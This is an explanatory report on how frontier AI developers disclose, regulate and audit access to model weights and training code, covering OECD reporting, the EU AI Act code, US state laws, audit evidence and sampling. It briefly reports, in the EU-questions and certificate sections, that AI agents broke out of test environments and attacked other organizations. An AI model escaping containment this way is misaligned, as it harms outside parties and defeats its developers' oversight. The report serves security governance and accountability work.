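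Anthropic sets out its commitments in two documents, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025. According to Anthropic, the framework covers how it protects model weights and serves as its compliance document for California's SB 53. The company says the voluntary policy may go beyond or otherwise differ from what regulators require, so someone who reads only one document could misjudge what Anthropic has committed to. The definitions also matter, since a footnote excluded many insiders from the ASL-3 standard in 2025.

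### Version 2.0 of the reporting framework

On May 28, 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework, which it had tested with organizations from seven countries. The new version is meant to be easier for small companies to complete, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and lets organizations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

The most visible change is in the answer format. The first version relied on free text, while the second combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, according to a guide for participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The seven sections remain, but some questions within them differ. Some multiple-choice questions allow several choices and the rest only one, according to the instructions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

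Organizations also now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems made by others. This should help with questions about access, because a company that only buys access to someone else's model usually has no weights or training code to protect. The distinction matters more as a wider range of organizations takes part. By the time the new version launched, 57 organizations had pledged to use it, according to the Japanese ministry, and they include the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando.

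Multiple-choice answers are easier to count than written answers, but they can hide the most important differences between developers. If a form offered "role-based access control" as an option, almost every developer could truthfully select it. The invented developer could select it whether its list had 60 accounts or 320. An option such as "a second person approves every request to read weights" would be more useful, because some developers would have to leave it blank.

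The choice of options therefore matters, and developers have some influence over it. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft took part in the informal, OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. People who run these systems know which questions make sense, but they may also prefer questions their employers can answer comfortably. Microsoft has argued that the industry needs more consistent measurement, because nobody can properly assess progress if every organization measures it differently.

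### Can anyone compare the answers?

In their January 2026 report for Brookings, an American research organization, Bogen and colleagues acknowledged that the first version had attracted diverse participants, but said it "limits comparability" and leaves its purpose, audience and use uncertain. The six security answers are indeed hard to compare. OpenAI described a rule for weights, Google described its security teams and Preferred Networks described product testing, so a reader can't rank the three.

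*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributed the wide variance in the first 20 reports partly to the unstructured form. The OECD's analysis of those reports found that approaches to identifying and evaluating risks were as diverse as the areas of concern. Because the answers were free text, it's hard to know how much of that diversity comes from what companies do and how much from what they chose to write about.

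The OECD viewed the reports favorably overall and saw in them a cultural shift toward voluntary transparency. However, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers of large AI models against a fixed set of indicators, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect changes in the index, which added new indicators and rated companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. The two findings are compatible, since more companies can publish reports while each answers fewer of the questions that outsiders would ask. The index mostly covers matters other than staff access, but it shows that researchers can compare developers when they decide on the questions first.

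### How much could developers safely publish?

The main objection to publishing more detail is that attackers could use it. A foreign intelligence service could use the names of the people who approve access to decide whom to recruit. If a company published the amount of copying that sets off an alarm, a thief could stay just below it. The OECD tells organizations not to include confidential or otherwise sensitive information, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to remove anything specific. OpenAI similarly said that it describes its training data only in general terms because it has to weigh the value of disclosure against trade secrets.

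This is a strong argument for keeping some facts private, but it doesn't justify how general most of the six answers are. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more elsewhere about how they approve and time-limit access. They evidently judged that attackers would gain little from knowing this. A thief who learns that a second person must approve each request still has to obtain or bypass that approval. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more generally in 1975 that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

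Developers could publish facts about the size and use of their access systems while withholding details that would help someone break in. The following division is a suggestion, not an existing standard.

| Could be public | Should stay private |
|---|---|
| Roughly how many people and how many service accounts can read the weights, and how many can copy them | Names of people and accounts |
| Whether a second person must approve access, and how long it lasts | Who the approvers are |
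| How many permissions managers checked and removed at the last access review | Which people or teams had too much access |
| How many exceptions and emergency overrides the company allowed | How to use them |
| How long departing staff typically keep any access | Accounts that are still open |
| Date and scope of the latest outside audit | Weaknesses the company hasn't fixed |

Approximate numbers would be enough for most of these. If the invented developer reported "50 to 100 accounts," an attacker would learn very little, but a reader could tell that the training repository wasn't open to all 320. RAND's suggested limits for SL3, though disputed, would help a reader interpret the figure for weights.

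Developers could still publish figures that make their controls look tighter than they are. A company might remove 30 engineers from the access list but let them reach the same files through one shared AI agent. Companies should therefore count service accounts separately and state how many people can give each one instructions. A low number of removals is also ambiguous. If managers checked 75 permissions and removed none, every permission may still have been needed, or the managers may have approved them all without looking. Reporting how many engineers changed teams during the same period would make the figure more informative, because engineers who move may no longer need their old access.

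Developers could share more sensitive details with a smaller audience. The OECD's rules for the first version let it request supporting information that it wouldn't publish. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) notes that smaller developers tend to share information directly in client contracts, and Preferred Networks told the OECD that it doesn't disclose test results unless a contract requires it. A large customer can sometimes ask for evidence that the public never sees. People without a contract, such as journalists, engineers at rival companies and members of the public, would need the basic numbers to be in the published report.

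## What do laws and auditors require as proof?

Readers of the OECD reports have to trust what a developer says about its own security. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents and fine it for breaking the EU's AI Act. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. These laws describe security duties in general terms, so auditors still rely mostly on older security standards to decide what counts as proof.

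### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the machines that hold them. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how a company can do this. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

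The *Code of Practice*, reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl (2025), requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. A signatory could perhaps still limit the goal to insiders with little access, as Anthropic did in its 2025 footnote, but it would have to describe that choice to the Commission.

An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, including:

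- a registry of every device and location that stores the weights;
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- explicit authorization of each person and program with access to the weights, checked at least every six months;
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights through an interface without extra protection;
- background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change the weights;
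- periodic tests of staff integrity.

The registry covers forgotten copies on less secure servers, which a list of authorized people would miss. The six-month interval between checks is also more specific than anything in the six voluntary security answers. But an engineer who changes teams the day after a check could keep her access for almost six months, so the developer would still need to remove it when she moves.

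The appendix sets no maximum number of people who can access weights and doesn't require a second person to approve access. It also protects training code much less than weights. General measures such as multi-factor sign-in cover the whole company, but the detailed ones concern the weights. To counter sabotage of training, the appendix lists checks of the training data for tampering but doesn't mention review of code changes, so a signatory could follow it and still let one engineer alter a training script alone.

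A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for the weights, since a thief could get a better model for free, but the weaker model's training code may still contain methods worth stealing.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal. It must also justify any replacement measures and explain how far the measures follow guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. Signatories must submit the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and usually update it every six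 months for their most capable models.

Officials therefore learn much more than the public does. But the developer writes the report itself, and the report is not due until launch, when the weights may already have existed for months. The code calls for independent security reviews where a company's internal expertise is inadequate, so a developer that considers its own staff competent may not commission one.

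### The Commission's first questions

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Those powers, listed in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), allow the Commission to demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

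Accounts differ slightly on how many companies received the requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported more than 30. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes a Euractiv report, gives that number for a separate set of questions about copyright. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen later said that questions on safety went to about 10 companies and questions on copyright to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

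Nemko Digital, which sells assurance services, reports that the safety questions cover how the developer protects models and physical infrastructure, including measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The questions also cover what access outside evaluators receive and what the developer does with their recommendations.

The AI Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, lets the Commission ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a list of user accounts or an approval log. The published reports don't make clear whether the Commission asked for such records or only for descriptions, which would prove much less.

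The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after their agents broke out of test environments during the summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, any effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

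### Three state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Mayer Brown (2025) says the framework must include how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." That wording doesn't mention training code. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

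A developer can comply with this part of the law by describing its practices, even if they are weak. The description has some legal force, because SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework and prohibits materially false statements about doing so. If a developer promises that a second person approves every request for weights, and its records show otherwise, the state's attorney general has a specific broken commitment to pursue. A violation would be much harder to establish if the developer had promised only "appropriate controls."

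Developers may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On those grounds, developers could withhold most figures about access.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same model. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits.

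Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

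Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls SB 315 a shift from transparency to verification. How much an auditor can verify will probably depend on what the developer promised. If the developer's framework limits access to the weights to "authorized staff," the developer could authorize all 300 employees and still comply. If the developer promises that no more than 30 people have access and that each request needs a second person's approval, an auditor can test both claims. Audits may therefore give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

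Illinois's penalties are small for a large company, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $3 million is 0.015 percent of revenue, while the EU's 3 percent penalty would be $600 million.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that auditors enroll with a state agency and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would help customers and officials find out whether anyone had complained about an audit firm, but it wouldn't by itself show that the firm's staff know how to examine a code platform.

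### What the security standards add

Auditors already have three widely used sets of requirements for access control. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalog of controls for US government systems, and many companies also use it. ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The table matches these requirements to the controls a developer would use.

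| Control at the developer | NIST SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and removing project members | AC-2, account management | 5.18, access rights | CC6.2 and CC6.3 |
| Limiting administrators' permissions | AC-6, least privilege | 8.2, privileged access rights | CC6.3 |
| Keeping one person from holding conflicting duties | AC-5, separation of duties | 5.3, segregation of duties | CC6.3 |
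| Deciding who may read training code | AC-6, least privilege | 8.4, access to source code | CC6.1 and CC6.3 |
| Deciding who may change it | CM-5, access restrictions for change | 8.4 and 8.32, change management | CC8.1 |

None of the clauses was written specifically for model weights, but they apply to an AI developer with little adjustment. They leave most of the important decisions to the company. AC-2 requires periodic reviews of accounts and prompt notice when someone leaves or changes jobs, but the company chooses the intervals. Two-party approval of changes is an optional addition to CM-5. ISO's clause on source code calls for the company to manage both read and write access "appropriately."

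A company largely writes the rules that its auditor then tests. Suppose one developer promises to remove departing staff's access within 30 days and takes 29, while another promises to do so within one day and takes two. The auditor would record an exception at the second company and none at the first, although the second company's practice is much safer.

### An auditor at work

An auditor examining access to training code and weights at the invented developer starts by defining the scope, which is the systhe will examine and the period he will cover. He needs to include at least the code platform, the identity provider, the build system, the research cluster and the storage bucket. If he leaves out the bucket, even a perfect result for the repository won't show who can copy the weights.

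Next he obtains a full list of everything he plans to test, which auditors call the population. He exports a list of every account with access to the training repository, including access through parent teams and the organization's default setting. He runs the export himself or watches someone run it, because an administrator could otherwise leave out a problematic account. The list should include the 40 engineers, 15 administrators and 20 programs.

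An audit's result can depend on which list the auditor uses. To test whether departing staff lose access, auditors should start with the personnel department's list of people who left. The IT department's list of closed accounts leaves out anyone whose account was never closed, so the test would miss them. Similarly, auditors should take code changes from the branch's own history, because a list of pull requests omits any code that an administrator sent directly to the branch.

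The auditor then tests the control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it. He reads the branch's settings and tries to merge an unapproved change from a test account. If the platform blocks an engineer but lets an administrator merge without approval, the design has a gap, even if no administrator has ever done so.

Testing operating effectiveness, which means whether the control worked throughout the period, takes longer. Suppose the auditor finds that only 14 of the repository's 20 service accounts have a named owner. The auditor also compares its 55 human members with personnel records and finds that 52 still belong there, two moved to a product team in the spring, and one left the company in March. The auditor would then check what those three people's accounts did after their access should have ended. Failing to remove access is a fault in the process even if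 the accounts went unused, and a download after that point may be theft.

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. A customer who wants to know whether engineers follow the review rule needs a Type 2 report.

### Evidence for each control

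Records that a system creates as it works are usually stronger evidence than documents that somebody prepares for the audit.

| Control | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Project membership | Full export of accounts, matched to personnel records | A team's list of who should have access |
| Removal of leavers | Last working day compared with the time each account and key stopped working | A signed exit checklist |
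| Protected branch | Current settings and every change to them during the period | A screenshot |
| Code review | Author, approver, approved version and time for each merge | A written review policy |
| Emergency bypass | Log of each use, with a reason and a later check | A statement that bypasses are rare |
| Two-party authorization for weights | Each approval, matched to the storage system's own record of reads | A list of approvers |
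| Access review | Permissions before and after, including any removals | A manager's signature |

A written policy shows only what the company wants its staff to do. A screenshot shows a setting at one moment, which the company usually chooses. If an administrator switched off the review rule for two hours in a year, a screenshot taken at a random time would have about a 0.02 percent chance of showing it. The record of changes to the setting would show when the rule was switched off and when it was switched back on.

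For weights, the auditor learns most from comparing two independent records. The approval system lists the access requests that colleagues granted, and the storage system lists each time someone opened the files. A read without a matching approval, which the approval records alone would not reveal, means there is a way around the process, perhaps through a service account.

If a manager removed someone's access during a review, that shows the manager looked at the list. If the manager removed nobody's, the auditor can arrange for a harmless test account to have access it doesn't need, then see whether the manager removes that access at the next review.

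This evidence is reliable only if the people being audited can't change the logs. If an administrator can switch off the review rule and delete the record of it, the rule will appear to the auditor to have been on all year. The system should therefore send each log entry immediately to a separate store run by people who don't administer the code platform. GitHub normally keeps its audit log for 180 days, and its records of Git operations, such as copying a repository, for only seven days, so the company has to export copies for a yearly audit.

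A chain of digital fingerprints makes later editing easier to detect. The system calculates each fingerprint *h* from the new log entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody deletes an entry from March, all the later fingerprints in the chain come out different. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the chain, so the auditor should keep a recent fingerprint outside the company for comparison. The auditor also can't use the chain to detect an event that the system never recorded.

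### How much a sample shows

Auditors traditionally test a sample, because reading every paper record would take too long. Suppose the 40 training engineers merge 10,000 changes in a year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds that a colleague approved each one.

If the true share of unapproved merges is *p*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

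(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 25 merges, the limit is 11.3 percent, so the clean sample is consistent with more than 1,000 of the year's 10,000 merges having no approval. The last column of the table assumes that ten of the 10,000 had no approval.

| Merges sampled, all approved | 95% upper limit on the unapproved share | Unapproved merges at that limit | Chance that a sample this size includes at least one of ten |
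|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 1,130 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 100 | 26% |

Samples of 25 and 60 are common in audits of controls that operate many times a day. They can show that a company usually follows its rule, which may be enough for a control against ordinary mistakes, but they are nearly useless for finding rare bypasses. If ten of 10,000 merges bypassed the control, an auditor would need to check almost 2,600 merges to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

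Tampering may require only one merge. If a dishonest administrator made a single unapproved change, a sample of 25 changes would have a 0.25 percent chance of including it.

The code platform has a record of every merge, so the auditor can check all 10,000 with a short program. For each change in the branch's history, the program can test whether:

- an approval exists and covers the final version;
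- the approver is a different person from the author, and not an AI agent acting for the author;
- the approver was authorized on that date;
- the review rule was switched on at the time.

The program would find all ten unapproved merges if the records are complete. The auditor can then investigate those ten instead of reading 25 that are probably fine. He should first test the program on a few merges that he knows break the rule, because a faulty query can return no exceptions even when some exist.

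Checking every merge doesn't show how carefully reviewers read the code, though an approval given after four seconds is a warning sign. It also doesn't find harmful changes that an honest colleague approved by mistake. To check for either problem, an engineer has to read a sample of the changes, preferably one weighted toward sensitive files such as data filters and the list of code owners.

### What a certificate can leave out

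A certificate or audit report covers only the systems in its scope, and the company has a large say in that scope. Customers who ask for a SOC 2 report mostly want to know what happens to their own data, so the report may cover the commercial service and leave out the cluster where researchers train the next model. A reader who sees "ISO 27001 certified" on a website should check whether the certificate's scope statement includes research systems, code repositories and weight storage.

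The company also normally chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict firm may lose the client to a more lenient one. Illinois requires the auditor to be independent, but the developer will still hire the auditor.

How auditors are chosen, paid and checked seems to affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several conditions at once, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging access controls, but a similar arrangement could work for AI developers, with the state assigning the auditor and collecting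 the fee.

Even an honest audit with a wide scope tests whether a company follows its rules, not whether those rules would stop a capable attacker. An auditor may confirm that every engineer used a hardware key all year, while an intruder gets in through a flaw in the software that checks the keys. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations, although both companies offered their customers SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Those incidents involved isolation during testing, and nobody has shown that the certificates covered it.

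### Attacks, inspections and other remedies

A developer can test its defenses more directly by paying specialists to attack them. The specialists might send an engineer a fake login page, try to reach the weights from an ordinary staff account, or ask an approver to grant a suspicious request. The EU code calls for frequent simulated attacks, scaled to the risk.

A successful simulated attack is clear evidence because it shows a route that works, but a failed one is harder to interpret. Under the sampling formula, one failed attempt puts an upper limit of 95 percent on the chance that a similar attempt would succeed, and five failures lower that limit only to 45 percent. These limits hold only if a real attacker would be no better than the testers. Most companies also limit simulated attacks by time, budget and law, and the testers can't threaten an engineer's relatives as a foreign intelligence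 service might.

Government testing avoids some conflicts of interest because the developer doesn't choose the examiner. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes EU rules, in force since August 10, on how developers must give the European Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it doesn't rely only on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

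These arrangements mainly test what a model can do and don't necessarily examine who can copy it. An official could find that a model is good at hacking without seeing the developer's access list. Inspecting that list requires different skills, and the Commission has few people to spare. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before the new powers took effect that 40 officials in the office worked on AI safety. An equal split among the ten or so developers that received the safety questions would give each about four officials to cover every kind of risk.

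In late 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Access records would be easier to start with, because the code platform and storage system already produce them, and an official can check them without running a model.

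Employees can provide another check on companies and auditors. An engineer who merged an unapproved change during an outage knows about it even if the log has disappeared. The Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects staff who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Mätzler notes that the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. Staff accounts have exposed one possible weakness, the broad access to OpenAI's shared repository, which the company's 2025 report to the OECD didn't mention. An employee who makes such a report may have a grievance or an incomplete view, so an investigator would still want the membership export for the date in question.
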